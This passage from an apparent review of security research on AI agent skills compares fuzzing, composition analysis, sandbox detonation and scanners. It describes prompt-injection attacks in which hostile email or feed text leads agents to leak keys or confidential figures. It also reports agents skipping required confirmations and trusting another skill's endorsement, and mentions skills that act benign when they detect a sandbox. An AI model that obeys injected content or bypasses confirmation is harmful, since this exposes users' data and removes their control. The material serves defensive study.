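A reviewer who looks for a mismatch between a rule and a script can find it by reading the skill. Predicting that an agent will decide "interactive mode" doesn't apply to it is much harder, so someone has to run the skill to find out.

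### How reliable is the oracle?

Once a trace has been labeled, SEFZ checks it with fixed code, so the same labels always produce the same verdict. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage over asking a language model to judge each run. But a language model also helps assign the labels. If it mislabels a vague reply as a clear yes, or a harmless request as a restricted one, the fixed code will consistently give the wrong verdict.

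The SEFZ paper acknowledges that its oracle is deterministic only after labelling. To reduce the risk of error, SEFZ directly records what happened to a script's confirmation prompt instead of trusting the agent's account. The paper also warns that labels can be too broad. Posting a comment and registering an address for automatic notifications both count as outbound network actions, so a rule about one could produce a false alarm about the other. The paper reports very few such cases, but it gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a comparison of the labels with human judgment.

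*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026), a similar project, did compare a language model's judgments with those of human annotators. The model judged whether each of a skill's instructions applied during a run and, if so, whether the agent followed it. Its judgments matched the annotators' 88.58% of the time on whether an instruction applied, but only 81.89% of the time when the verdict on compliance was included. SEFZ's labels describe single events and may be easier to get right, but a similar error rate would make its count of 120 less reliable.

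Merging the three runs could also cause false alarms. Suppose that in one run the agent looks up a document and reports its title. In another, it asks for confirmation, looks up the same document and deletes it. If SEFZ treats the two look-ups as one event, the merged graph contains a path that the agent never took, from the request to the look-up to the deletion without confirmation.

Li and colleagues merge the runs deliberately, to capture the worst an agent might do. SEFZ also checks that a confirmation came before the action, so it would probably not report this example as a violation. Li and colleagues do not explain how the check orders events from three separate conversations. A simpler safeguard would be to report a violation only if at least one of the three runs contains the whole path.

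The 29.9% reflects repeated testing, since SEFZ runs at least 15 tests, or 45 runs, before it stops testing a skill with no violations. If an agent skipped a confirmation in one run out of 20, it would do so at least once in 45 independent runs about 90% of the time. The rate therefore measures how many skills can fail under persistent testing. A user who makes one request faces a much lower risk, though one failure in 20 is still far too many for a skill that controls a front door.

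The count of 120 may also include skills that broke none of their own rules, because SEFZ applies general safety goals to every skill. It checks for unconfirmed deletions, remote commands and access to login material, even if the skill has no rule about them. Without such a rule, a finding may be worth reporting, but it isn't a violation of the skill's own specification. The login goal could flag a skill for reading its own API key, since the cred label covers reading as well as sending. Li and colleagues describe all 120 skills as breaking their declared guardrails but don't say whether any failed only a general goal.

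### Is a false claim of authority an ordinary request?

Some of SEFZ's messages put pressure on the agent. A simulated user may claim to own a document, invent an emergency or say that a manager has already approved the action. The agent can't check these claims, and in some tests they are false. Calling these messages ordinary requests seems inaccurate.

Li and colleagues reply that "benign" means the user isn't trying to attack the system. They argue that real users do mention deadlines and approvals, sometimes wrongly, and that a guardrail is already broken if it works only when the agent can verify such claims. They don't count messages as benign if they interfere with the agent's instructions, for example by impersonating the system.

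That is a reasonable answer for a rule that requires someone else's approval, but it is less convincing when the user is the person entitled to approve. If the owner of a document says "I'm the owner, just delete it", many people would regard that as confirmation, even if the skill requires a separate "yes". The agent has then broken the rule as written without deleting anything the owner wanted to keep. The lock case involved no such pressure. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 120 skills failed after a plain request, a count that would settle much of this objection.

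### The skill's fault or the agent's?

Li and colleagues assume that the agent works correctly and attribute every violation to the skill's design. That seems fair for contradictory rules or a missing script, but the smart-home skill is less clear-cut. The ClawHub listing for *Home Assistant* states that the agent, not the script, must get confirmation in the conversation before running any command on a lock. If this is the skill from the test, the agent ignored a clear instruction, and the faulty script only removed a second safeguard.

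*SkillAxe* (2026), a system for improving skills, uses a language model to extract a skill's rules and estimate how much each failure was due to weak guidance and how much to the agent ignoring a sound instruction. It then scores the agent's compliance and the skill's quality separately. Only a low score for quality means that the instructions need rewriting.

Skill authors can sometimes help even when the agent is at fault. Tan and colleagues took tasks that agents had failed and emphasised the instructions the agents had disobeyed, without adding new ones. On average, the agents then completed 16.0% of the tasks. These were ordinary work tasks, so the figure may not apply to safety rules.

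SEFZ's experiments can't show whether the skill or the model caused a guardrail to fail, because they all used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in one product, OpenClaw. Running the same conversations with several models would help distinguish the two. If every model broke a guardrail, the skill's author would probably need to rewrite that guardrail, but if only one did, that model would be the more likely cause.

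## How are skills that are harmful only in combination found?

Suppose a user installs two skills. One backs up login keys by copying them to a shared cache folder. The other, by a different author, uploads recent files from that folder to a public site for debugging. Its author assumed the folder would hold only error logs. Each skill is reasonable on its own, but an agent that uses the first and then the second publishes the user's keys. A hostile web page could prompt the agent to do this without changing either skill.

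The example comes from Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*. They define a *composite vulnerability* as a weakness that arises when two or more skills interact, even though each is harmless or low-risk on its own. Skills can interact because they share the agent's context and usually the same machine, so one skill's output can reach another through a file, an environment variable or the conversation. Unlike the tools in ChainFuzzer's chains, the skills may come from publishers who have never heard of each other.

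Checking skills one at a time, however carefully, can't rule out harmful combinations. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe but reach a forbidden capability together, and that the smallest such case needs three capabilities. For example, an agent can leak a private file only if it can both read the file and send data out.

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents combine skills harmfully, using purpose-built test cases called SCR-Bench. In 150 of the cases, one skill finds a target, such as a file or a device, and another can change it. Averaged over nine models, harm occurred in 0% of runs with only the first skill, 1.4% with only the second and 33.6% with both. With both skills, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

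Other cases test whether an agent mistakes advice for permission. Agents approved 15.7% of risky requests after reading unrelated material and 34.0% after another skill gave a favourable but non-binding assessment. In a third group, a review skill's endorsement raised the rate of harmful installations from 1.1% to 83.9%. This group tests misplaced trust more than harm from combining harmless skills, since what the agent installs is already harmful.

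### How fast the combinations multiply

A library of *n* skills contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of larger groups grows much faster:

| Skills | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of five |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 |
| 196 | 19,110 | 1,235,780 | 2.3 billion |
| 13,598 | 92 million | 419 billion | 3.9 billion billion |

The last row uses the size of one recent collection from ClawHub. A marketplace can't test every group, so it has to choose which ones to test. A user with 20 skills who wants to add another has only 20 new pairs to check.

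### Comparing plans with and without skills

*SkillFuzz* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) looks for skills that are harmful only in combination from the marketplace's side. Many agents write a plan before they act, and SkillFuzz examines that plan instead of running the skills, so the marketplace doesn't need a copy of each user's files and accounts.

A language model first summarises each skill as a *skill contract*. For the form-filling skill, the contract might be:

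| Part | Content |
| :- | :- |
| Preconditions | The user has supplied a PDF form |
| Postconditions | A completed copy exists |
| What it modifies | The folder that holds the copy |
| Invariants (what must stay true) | The original is unchanged |
| Domain | PDF documents |
| Types of action | Read, write, ask the user |
| Confidence in the summary | 0.9 |

SkillFuzz drops skills unrelated to the task and ranks the remaining pairs by how much their contracts conflict. A skill that compresses every PDF in place would conflict with the form filler, because it would change a file that the form filler is supposed to leave unchanged. Pairs that include a skill with a low-confidence contract move up the ranking, since vague instructions make unexpected behavior more likely.

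An agent then plans the task twice, first with no skills and then with a chosen combination. SkillFuzz turns each plan into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculates

plan drift = 1 − similarity

If the two plans have a similarity of 0.42, the drift is 0.58. SkillFuzz ignores drift below 0.15 and treats drift of 0.5 or more as severe. When drift is at least 0.15, another model searches the plan for *implicit intents*, which are aims that neither the task nor any single skill called for.

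The score rewards drift only if the intent is new:

score = drift × novelty

Novelty is 1 if the intent's similarity to every earlier finding is below 0.75, and 0 otherwise. The example therefore scores 0.58 if the intent is new and 0 if SkillFuzz has already found it. Without this condition, the search could keep collecting points for the same discovery. (The published pseudocode uses a sliding scale for novelty, but the reported totals match the 0-or-1 version.)

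### Choosing which skills to activate

SkillFuzz explores the combinations with *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each point in the tree is a set of active skills, and each branch adds one more, up to five. To choose a branch, SkillFuzz calculates

*r* + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *r* is the branch's average score, *n* is how often SkillFuzz has tried it, and *N* is how often it has tried the set from which the branch grows. Suppose *N* is 20. A branch that averages 0.40 after four tries gets 0.40 + 1.22 = 1.62. One that averages 0.10 after a single try gets 0.10 + 2.45 = 2.55, so SkillFuzz explores it next, despite its lower average. The second term shrinks as the tries add up, and the average then matters more.

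SkillFuzz also uses the contracts to choose which skill to add. If the current set has already produced a new intent, SkillFuzz picks a skill whose contract is close in meaning to both the active skills and the latest intent. Otherwise it picks at random. It asks for three plans for each new set and averages their scores.

### What SkillFuzz found

Hu and colleagues found 1,188 implicit intents using a library of 196 skills, ten tasks and eight planning models, with 200 rounds of search for each task. Every model produced some, from 40 for GPT-4.1-mini to 257 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model's average drift was between 0.16 and 0.37, below the severe level. Among three DeepSeek versions that differed mainly in size, the larger ones produced fewer implicit intents. None of the eight models is close to today's strongest, which may therefore drift less.

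The intents fell into four groups, with one example given for each:

| Task | Active skills | What the agent planned to do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Edit a PDF | gtts, audiobook | Also save the text as an MP3 |
| Standardise manufacturing codes | vulnerability-csv-reporting and two others | Write a CSV report instead of the required JSON file |
| Remove silences from a video | whisper-transcription and three others | Send the audio to an outside transcription service |
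| Answer questions about financial reports | contribution-analysis, csv-processing | Modify the original data files |

To see whether such plans lead to actions, the team took the 98 combinations it judged riskiest and ran them in a sandbox. A Claude-based agent received the skills but made its own plan. The predicted intent appeared in 79 of the 98 runs (80.6%). The rate was nearly the same whether a DeepSeek or a GPT model had made the original plan, though judging by the percentages, only 21 of the 98 plans came from GPT models.

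This is good evidence that the side effects aren't limited to one planner. The 80.6% rate may not hold for all 1,188 intents, though, because Hu and colleagues chose the most extreme cases. They also don't report running the same tasks without the skills, or with one skill at a time, so some of the 79 side effects might have happened anyway.

### Does plan drift measure harm?

Plan drift measures how much the plan changed, so it can't distinguish a nuisance like an unwanted MP3 from what could be a serious breach, like sending private audio to an outside company. Useful skills should change the plan too, since an agent gains nothing from skills that leave its plan exactly the same.

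It is also unclear how many of these intents come from combining skills. In three of the four examples, the side effect is apparently one skill's purpose: gtts and audiobook turn text into speech, vulnerability-csv-reporting writes CSV reports, and whisper-transcription transcribes audio. Loading that skill alone for an unrelated task might have caused the same side effect. Hu and colleagues' definition excludes aims that a single skill prescribes, but SkillFuzz compares each plan only with the plan made without skills. Comparing each plan with those made using each skill alone would be a better test.

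Drift may also rise simply because more skills are active. With five skills, 66.5% of plans drifted severely, about 14 times the share with one skill. This complicates the comparison with other search methods:

| Search method | Intents found | Severe intents | Average number of active skills |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| SkillFuzz | 116 | 90 | 4.28 |
| Random | 121 | 64 | 3.05 |
| Tree search without contract guidance | 101 | 55 | 4.56 |

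SkillFuzz found 41% more severe intents than random search, but it also loaded about 40% more skills at a time. The search without contract guidance (last row) loaded even more skills but found fewer severe intents, which suggests that the number of skills isn't the whole explanation. The comparison covers only one task and one planning model. Loading the same number of unrelated, harmless skills would show how much drift comes from the number of skills alone.

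GPT-4o-mini both identified the intents and judged whether they had occurred in the sandbox, so if it was wrong about what a task allowed, it could make the same mistake twice. A person could check a sample of the 98 records fairly quickly.

### Checking whether skills can pass data to each other

Other researchers start from what each skill can access. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined all 211,575 pairs of 651 ClawHub skills that had each passed the researchers' single-skill check. They flagged a pair if its combined access matched one of ten forbidden patterns, such as being able to both read files and send data out.

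The method flagged 22.25% of the pairs, but most of these were false alarms. A person reviewed 200 of the matches, and about 18% were real risks when weighted by how common each pattern was. That would be roughly 4% of all pairs if a pair's matches tend to be right or wrong together. The reviewer had already seen two language models' verdicts, which may have influenced the result.

Wang and colleagues also ran a type of control that SkillFuzz lacks. They gave six models the same request to download and run a program, and changed only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with a pair whose combined access matched the attack. The models replied in text and had no tools, so the experiment measured only their willingness. Still, the results show that a dangerous pair doesn't necessarily make an agent more willing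 to do harm. In many products the agent can already read files and use the network without any skill, so the pair may not add much access either.

KnotScryer, a tool by Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, sets a stricter test. It links two skills only if all of these conditions hold:

- the first skill's output is a type of data that the second can use
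- the agent can see that output
- the agent can supply the second skill's input
- the skills' files contain evidence for the link

KnotScryer then searches for paths along which private or untrusted data could reach a dangerous operation. Among 1,062 popular skills, matching data types alone produced more than a million links. KnotScryer's conditions removed 85.3% of these, and its search reduced the rest to 13 candidate paths.

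KnotScryer found 612 paths in the full collection of 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. The team tested each path by placing hostile text in content that the first skill would read, such as an email or a web page. Across nine combinations of agent and model, the attacks succeeded on an average of 79.2% of the paths within two attempts. In one case, an agent with separate skills for reading and sending email sent confidential contract figures to an attacker. When the team removed the sending skill and repeated the test, the agent refused, which is direct evidence that this attack needed both skills.

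ClawHub's standard for labeling a skill clean was lenient, though. A Cisco scanner passed every skill in only 84 of the 612 paths and flagged at least one skill in 522. KnotScryer also doesn't cover skills that communicate through shared folders, so it would probably miss the backup and debugging pair.

### Checking a new skill against those already installed

Gandhi and colleagues' scanner examines both the skill a user wants to install and the skills they already have. It looks for shared folders, weaknesses in the new skill, and dangerous paths through the whole set.

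Its local checks combine static analysis with review by a language model, as other scanners do, and also examine where a skill downloads software from. On a random sample of 1,000 skills from MalSkillBench, the local checks had 98.7% precision and 91.0% recall.

For the composite check, the scanner draws a graph with the skills as points. It links two skills if one writes a file or an environment variable that the other reads, or if one calls the other by name. It also links skills that hand off through the conversation, where one finds a target or gives a verdict, such as "approved", and the other acts on it. A language model can suggest further links. The scanner then applies seven rules, one of which looks for a path of up to six links from sensitive data to a skill that sends data out.

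A second model call tries to confirm each suspected path. It has to quote evidence from the skills' files for four conditions, which in the opening example would be:

| Condition | Backup and debugging skills |
| :- | :- |
| The first skill produces something | It copies login keys to the cache folder |
| The second skill uses it | It uploads recent files from that folder |
| The agent can connect the two by itself | The user doesn't have to choose the files |
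| The result exceeds what the user authorised | The keys become public |

The team tested the composite check on 1,325 sets of skills, mostly adapted from SCR-Bench:

| Method | Risky sets found (of 668) | Harmless sets flagged (of 657) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 665 | 9 |
| SkillsGuard, a scanner from another project | 663 | 214 |
| A language model reading each set as a whole | 657 | 362 |

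The graph and the confirmation step clearly help, since a model without them flagged more than half of the harmless sets. But the scores may not carry over to real skills, because the two conversational hand-offs closely match the situations that SCR-Bench was built to test. Without a model, the graph and rules detected 146 of the 150 cases in which one skill finds a target for another, but none of the 117 in which an agent mistakes advice for permission.

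Gandhi and colleagues also scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. Three outside analysts confirmed 53 of the 59 local findings, which came from 41 distinct flaws, and none of the affected skills was malicious. The composite check found only two vulnerabilities:

- One skill retrieves old conversations and another posts to Slack. Hostile text in an old conversation could make the agent send an unauthorised message. This worked in 2 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 7 of 12 with GLM-5.
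- One skill monitors news feeds and another tests a login connection. A hostile feed item could make the agent send the user's access token to an attacker. This worked in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 6 of 12 with GLM-5.

Local analysis had reported nothing in any of the four skills.

### How common are dangerous combinations?

The results imply very different rates. Wang and colleagues' estimate is equivalent to about 40,000 risky pairs per million. KnotScryer's 612 paths come to about seven per million possible pairs, although some paths may involve more than two skills. Gandhi and colleagues' two findings come to fewer than two per million. SkillFuzz's 1,188 intents can't be converted into a rate because they come from repeated searches of the same small library.

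Most of the gap comes from differences in the evidence each team required. Wang and colleagues counted pairs whose combined access made a risk plausible, while the other two looked for a specific route for the data. For someone with 20 randomly chosen skills, Wang and colleagues' rate would mean about eight risky pairs, and KnotScryer's would mean roughly a one in 800 chance of having even one. The lower rates are probably closer to the number of attacks that would work, but are likely underestimates. Nobody knows how many paths either tool missed, and people don't choose skills at random, since someone who installs an email reader is more likely than most to want an email sender.

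A user who learns of a dangerous pair may not have to give up either function. For the Slack case, Gandhi and colleagues' scanner recommended a different Slack skill that sends messages through a tool with its own approval setting. The user can then require approval for every message without approving every other command. Of the 55 fixes for the team's 53 local and two composite findings, 47 blocked the attack in all three attempts while the skill still worked, six gave partial protection, and the team couldn't test the other two. The team counts a fix as partial if all it does is tell the agent to ask the user first, because hostile text might persuade the agent to ignore that instruction.

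## What does running a skill in a sandbox reveal?

An author can disguise a malicious skill's instructions and code, but a skill that steals passwords still has to read them and send them somewhere. A reviewer can watch for those actions in a sandbox. Running the skill can also show whether the agent ever reaches a suspicious line of code and what happens when it does.

Two problems make the results hard to interpret. The *trigger problem* is that a skill may behave harmfully only with a particular request, file, account or date, so it will appear safe in a test that lacks that trigger. The *attribution problem* is that the agent might have done the same suspicious thing without the skill.

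*MalSkillBench* gives some idea of how often a malicious skill's attack fails to trigger in a sandbox. It generated 3,757 skills designed to misbehave in specific ways, ran each with a request that suited its advertised purpose, and confirmed the attack in 85.6% of cases. The rate was 94.5% for attacks in code and 75.8% for attacks in written instructions, where runs in which the agent recognised the attack and refused also counted as confirmed. Some of the failures may have come from broken code, but the testers also had an advantage that a marketplace lacks, because they knew what each skill was supposed to do.

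### Following sensitive data through a run

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, which runs a skill in one sandboxed agent session. It bases its verdict on system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server. It does not use the agent's own account of what it did.

Some skills write new instructions while they run, so a scanner that reads the folder beforehand misses them. SkillDetonate treats every file a skill creates in its own folder as part of the skill. If a new file looks like written instructions, SkillDetonate gives it to the agent in the same session, and the agent follows it as if it had come with the skill.

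Sensitive data is harder to follow. An ordinary monitor can see an agent open a file of login keys and later send a message, but not whether the keys passed through the model's context in between. SkillDetonate handles this with markers:

1. When the agent opens the key file, the sandbox returns a unique marker, such as #data1, in place of the contents.
2. If the agent later writes #data1 in a message or a command, the value must have come from that file.
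3. If a script encodes or compresses the marker, the text is no longer recognisable. SkillDetonate therefore treats everything a program writes after reading marked data as marked too.
4. If marked data reaches an outside server, SkillDetonate checks whether that server is on an approved list.

The verdict on a skill comes from checking these records against two policies. The confidentiality policy forbids sending data from sensitive files to any server that isn't on the list. Once the agent has read the skill, the integrity policy restricts the agent's writes to approved folders and forbids the skill from installing or running programs from untrusted sources.

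The integrity policy would cover the ClawHavoc campaign's fake helper programs even if no data left the machine. But money-radar, which only fetched a list and gave biased financial advice, would probably pass both policies. The phone-call skill clawcall sends its own key to its own service. SkillDetonate would report this as theft if the key were in a sensitive file and the server were not on the approved list.

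Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a set of artificial attacks, using each skill in its original form and in two disguised forms. It detected 96.7% of the malicious skills and flagged three of the 150 harmless ones (2.0%). The disguises defeated most of the static scanners in the study but made little difference to SkillDetonate.

The detection rate averaged 87.3% on real malicious skills from MalSkillBench, but this covers only the 622 of 703 skills whose harmful behavior the team could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. If the other 81 count as misses, the rate for the undisguised skills falls from 87.6% to about 78%. The lower figure is closer to what a marketplace could expect, since it can't exclude such skills in advance. Cisco's static scanner found 98.6% of the same undisguised skills. Most of them came from a few large campaigns, which makes them easier to catch with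 fixed rules, so static scanning can detect more than sandbox testing when attackers reuse a known method.

In most of the misses, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. Other skills needed a live server, an API key or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit. A skill may also check whether it is running in a sandbox and, if so, do nothing harmful. Ji and colleagues suggest more realistic environments, repeated runs with varied requests, and an agent trained to follow every branch of a skill's instructions.

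SkillDetonate performed worse when either of its two features was removed. Without data tracking, the detection rate hardly changed, but the false alarm rate rose from 2.0% to 16.0%, because a skill that only opens a sensitive file then looks much like one that steals it. When SkillDetonate no longer passed new instructions to the agent, the detection rate fell to 74.7%.

### Choosing requests to suit the skill

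A general request may never trigger the dangerous part of a skill. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a file organiser with a rule that quietly selects certain files "for review". The rule reads like ordinary file management, and the problem shows only when the folder contains a file of login details.

The system designs its tests around each skill. A language model first lists the tools the skill might use, the sensitive material it could access and the attacks this would allow. The model then writes an ordinary-sounding request that should exercise those parts of the skill. The system creates whatever the request needs, such as documents, fake credentials or entries in the agent's memory. OpenClaw then carries out the request with only that skill enabled.

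If a run fails for a technical reason, another model repairs the setup and tries again, up to a limit. The system also supplies imitations of some outside programs, including a Gmail tool, and these record what the skill tries to do. A model then reads the whole record and chooses one of four verdicts: benign executed, harmful executed, harmful blocked or uncertain.

"Harmful blocked" means the agent noticed the attack and refused. In one test, the agent opened the scripts of a report-writing skill, found code that would send its login profile to an outside server, and declined to run them. The verdict seems right, but the agent reached it by reading the code, much as a language model reviewing the skill would.

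Runtime Skill Audit detected 44 of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged four of 50 harmless ones. The most accurate static scanner in the comparison detected 35 and wrongly flagged six. The harmless skills came from OpenClaw's public collection and the malicious ones came from research collections of attacks, so the two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to malice. Lan and Xiao also note that 100 skills can't represent every kind of attack.

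### Running the same task without the skill

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) deals with both the trigger problem and the attribution problem. It first determines what access the advertised task needs. It then checks the skill's files for behavior that might exceed that access and plans a test for each suspected case. Every plan must cite the text or code that prompted it.

Each test uses two simulated environments. The ordinary one contains only what the task requires. The other also contains a decoy, such as a fake login token, chosen to set off the suspected behavior. SkillSentry runs the task in both environments, with and without the skill. For a document formatter that secretly looks for tokens, the four runs might go like this:

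| Environment | Without the skill | With the skill |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary | Formats the document | Formats the document |
| With a fake token | Formats the document | Formats the document and uploads the token |

SkillSentry removes from each right-hand cell anything that also happened in the cell to its left. Only the upload in the second row remains, so the skill caused it and the token triggered it. The runs without the skill matter because agents often explore. If the agent had opened the token file in every run that contained one, just to see what was in the folder, a tester without those runs to compare against might have blamed the skill.

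A single pair of runs can still mislead, because agents don't behave the same way every time. Suppose an agent does something odd in 20% of runs, whether or not it has the skill. In 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of pairs, the odd action will then appear only in the run with the skill. SkillSentry reduces this risk by also requiring that the action was completed, that the skill's files explain it and that the advertised task didn't need it.

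Comparing runs with and without the skill adds less when the test runs one of the skill's own scripts, because the run without the skill has no such script. SkillSentry found that a supposedly read-only dashboard had a setup script that made a shared folder writable by everyone. Nothing similar happened without the skill.

A skill can also make an agent omit a step it would otherwise take. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studies how useful skills are by comparing runs with and without them. In one pair of runs, the agent with the skill stopped after the skill's last step, while the agent without it went on to validate its work. A security reviewer could use the same comparison to look for missing safety checks.

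SkillSentry's experiments suggest that planning matters a great deal. When it ran skills without first reading them for suspicious behavior, it found only 8% of the malicious skills on one benchmark and 4% on MalSkillBench. The 4% figure is hard to reconcile with how MalSkillBench was built, since most of its malicious skills were included because an ordinary request had already triggered their malicious behavior. The low rate may reflect SkillSentry's simulated environment and strict standard of proof more than how often such skills stay inactive.

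When the test left out the runs without the skill, the false alarm rate rose from 3.2% to 10.0%. Judging by the percentages, this version was tried on only about 50 harmless skills, so the increase is about three or four extra false alarms.

SkillSentry also labels some skills malicious when the evidence shows only that they are unsafe. A skill called Oura Briefing promised to ask before deleting temporary files, but its script contained no such check. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task twice without confirming anything. The skill deleted the files both times, while a run without the skill left them alone. This proves the promise was false, but it doesn't show whether the author was malicious or forgot to write the check.

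### Combining reading, running and reasoning

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-layer system. The static layer searches a skill with 58,674 rules and keeps the matches as clues. In the sandbox layer, Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill for up to five minutes with dummy data, skipping anything dangerous and recording what it refused to do. In the last layer, a group of Qwen models examines the evidence and gives a verdict.

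Fixed code scores the sandbox evidence before the Qwen models see it. Each suspicious pattern starts at 40, 70 or 100 points for severity, and the code adjusts this for the strength of the evidence. The total is

score = min(100, strongest pattern + 0.1 × sum of the others + bonus)

Independent pieces of evidence can add a bonus of at most 15 points. Suppose the agent blocks a highly dangerous instruction that is plainly in the skill's files, worth 85 points, and the sandbox also records a minor action worth 40. The score before any bonus is 85 + 4 = 89, well above the threshold of 35.

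The team gave the same Qwen models different combinations of evidence about 140 skills:

| Evidence | Malicious skills found (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) | F1 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Contents and sandbox findings | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Static findings made the models much less likely to label a skill malicious, which removed most of the false alarms but also nearly half of the correct detections. Sandbox findings reduced false alarms and increased correct detections. With both kinds of findings, the models caught five more malicious skills than with sandbox findings alone and raised no additional false alarms.

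It isn't clear how much of the gain came from running the skills. The sandbox findings include Claude's refusals and remarks, so the Qwen models also received the judgments of another model that had read the skill. Asking Claude to read the skills without running them would separate the two effects.

The last layer can also override a correct sandbox result. A skill called research-lookup scored 27.5 in the sandbox, below the threshold, but the final verdict was malicious, with a score of 92, because the models misclassified a vendor's normal installation command and an ordinary login with an API key.

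### Cost, repeatability and false alarms

These detectors faced different test sets, so their results can't be used to rank them:

| Detector | Test set | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| SkillDetonate | SkillJect | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| SkillDetonate | Real skills from MalSkillBench | 87.3% | Not tested |
| Runtime Skill Audit | 100 mixed skills | 88.0% | 8.0% |
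| SkillSentry | SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 4.2% |
| SkillSentry | MalSkillBench | 94.7% | 2.3% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 140 mixed skills | 85.0% | 8.3% |

Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when malicious skills are rare. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills with 100 malicious ones, SkillDetonate would flag about 87 malicious skills and 198 harmless ones, based on its detection rate for real skills and its 2.0% false-alarm rate. About 31% of the flagged skills would be malicious, compared with 4.5% for SkillScreen. But the false-alarm rate was measured on only 50 harmless skills, in three versions each, and the true rate could be several times higher.

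SkillDetonate takes 153 seconds and uses about 14,100 tokens per skill. SkillSentry takes 52 to 119 seconds, depending on the benchmark, but uses roughly 55,000 to 195,000 tokens. At SkillDetonate's speed, one machine would need nearly five years to test a million skills, and 100 machines would need about 18 days. Running cheaper checks first and sandboxing only the skills they flag would save money, but any skills those checks missed would never be tested in the sandbox.

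Repeatability is mostly untested. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill in the sandbox once and warn that another run might go differently. SkillDetonate's policies always give the same verdict on the same record, but the agent may act differently next time. If an attack has a probability *p* of appearing in any one run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

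If a single run has a 60% chance of revealing the attack, three independent runs would reveal it 94% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the attack requires an account that the sandbox doesn't have, because the chance is then zero on every run.

### What a clean run means

A clean run is good evidence only if the agent reached the suspicious operation while the sandbox was recording it. Zhao and colleagues applied this standard when checking findings from their scanner, SCS. They planted different fake credentials in each run so they could trace a leak to a particular skill. They considered a finding refuted only if the agent carried out the operation under full monitoring and the predicted harm didn't follow. If the agent refused or ran out of time, the result was inconclusive.

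SkillSentry similarly reports a test as unresolved if it can't reach the behavior in question. Yang and colleagues advise treating anything a detector couldn't inspect as uncertain rather than as a sign of malice.

A sandbox can make agents look safer than they are. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), an independent check confirmed that the harmful command had executed in just one of 5,629 runs. The paper attributes this to a two-minute limit and a restrictive sandbox rather than to caution by the agents, which were typically cut off after announcing that they would run the command.

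Some harm may also happen only after the test ends. *AgentSpy* (2026), a monitoring system, detected 14 of 18 malicious actions that agents carried out and raised no false alarms in 32 other runs. In all four misses, a script had added an attacker's address to a project's settings. This would cause damage only when the agent uploaded the project to that address, which it never did during the test.

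Another agent may also respond differently to the same skill. *AgentTrap* (2026) argues that static analysis can't establish whether a particular combination of model, agent software and environment will handle a malicious skill safely. A sandbox can test one combination, but the result may not hold for others.

Finally, a clean run covers only the skill as it was on the day of the test. The skill could change later, as the clones on skills.sh did, and so could a web page it takes instructions from.

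## How reliable are the detectors?

ClawHub checks skills with several scanners, which often disagree about what to flag. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three of them on 67,453 skills, using the latest public version of each on 31 May 2026:

| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged |
| :- | :- | :- |
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) |
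| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared access | 32,856 (48.7%) |

Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three scanners. For any pair of scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

The 10.4% overlap between static analysis and SkillSpector makes their disagreement look worse than it is, because SkillSpector flagged about seven times as many skills. Even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis did, the overlap would have been only 13.5%. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, well above the 49% expected by chance.

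Scanners can also disagree without either being wrong, because they check for different things. A skill called granola openly copies its user's meeting notes to local files, using a login the user already has. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100 because of the access the user is accepting, while ClawHub's final verdict was "clean" because the skill does what it claims.

### How ClawHub reaches one verdict

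ClawHub's ClawScan system uses a language model to classify each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious, rather than counting how many scanners flagged it. The model receives the scanners' results, along with information about the skill's origin, metadata and moderation. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. The model classified 61.9% of the skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) as malicious. About a third of the clean skills had a SkillSpector warning, and 50 of the malicious ones had no warning from any scanner.

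Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners specialise. As evidence, they report that VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. But 192 of those skills had no SkillSpector result, and SkillSpector flagged all 14 of the others. The 6.8% therefore does not measure how many malicious skills SkillSpector misses.

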